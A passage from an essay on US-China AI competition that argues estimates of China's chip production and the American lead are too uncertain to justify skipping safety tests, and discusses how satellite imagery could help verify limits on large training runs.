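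A deeper problem with planning around a rival's weakness is that American estimates of it are uncertain. The Commerce Department's figure for China's 2025 chip production was a quarter of what Huawei alone shipped. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times its lowest. CSIS expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, perhaps by putting large clusters of chips in old aluminium smelters, and thinks the United States might discover a major Chinese advance one to two years late. That delay is longer than the American lead. A government that slowed down only because it thought China was far behind might find out too late that it was wrong.

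The case for rushing also rests on an uncertain estimate, Sacks's figure of six to nine months for the American lead. A company that skips safety tests to protect a lead of that size takes a definite risk to avoid an uncertain one. Whether a new model is safe to release doesn't depend on how many chips Huawei makes. The case for slowing down has to rest on what the models might do, and the size of the American lead affects only how much the United States would lose by slowing down.

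Talks could reduce some of the guesswork, because large data centres are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI estimated the size of Horinger without the Chinese government's help, partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would need more evidence than satellite images, which can be used to count cooling units but not to determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.
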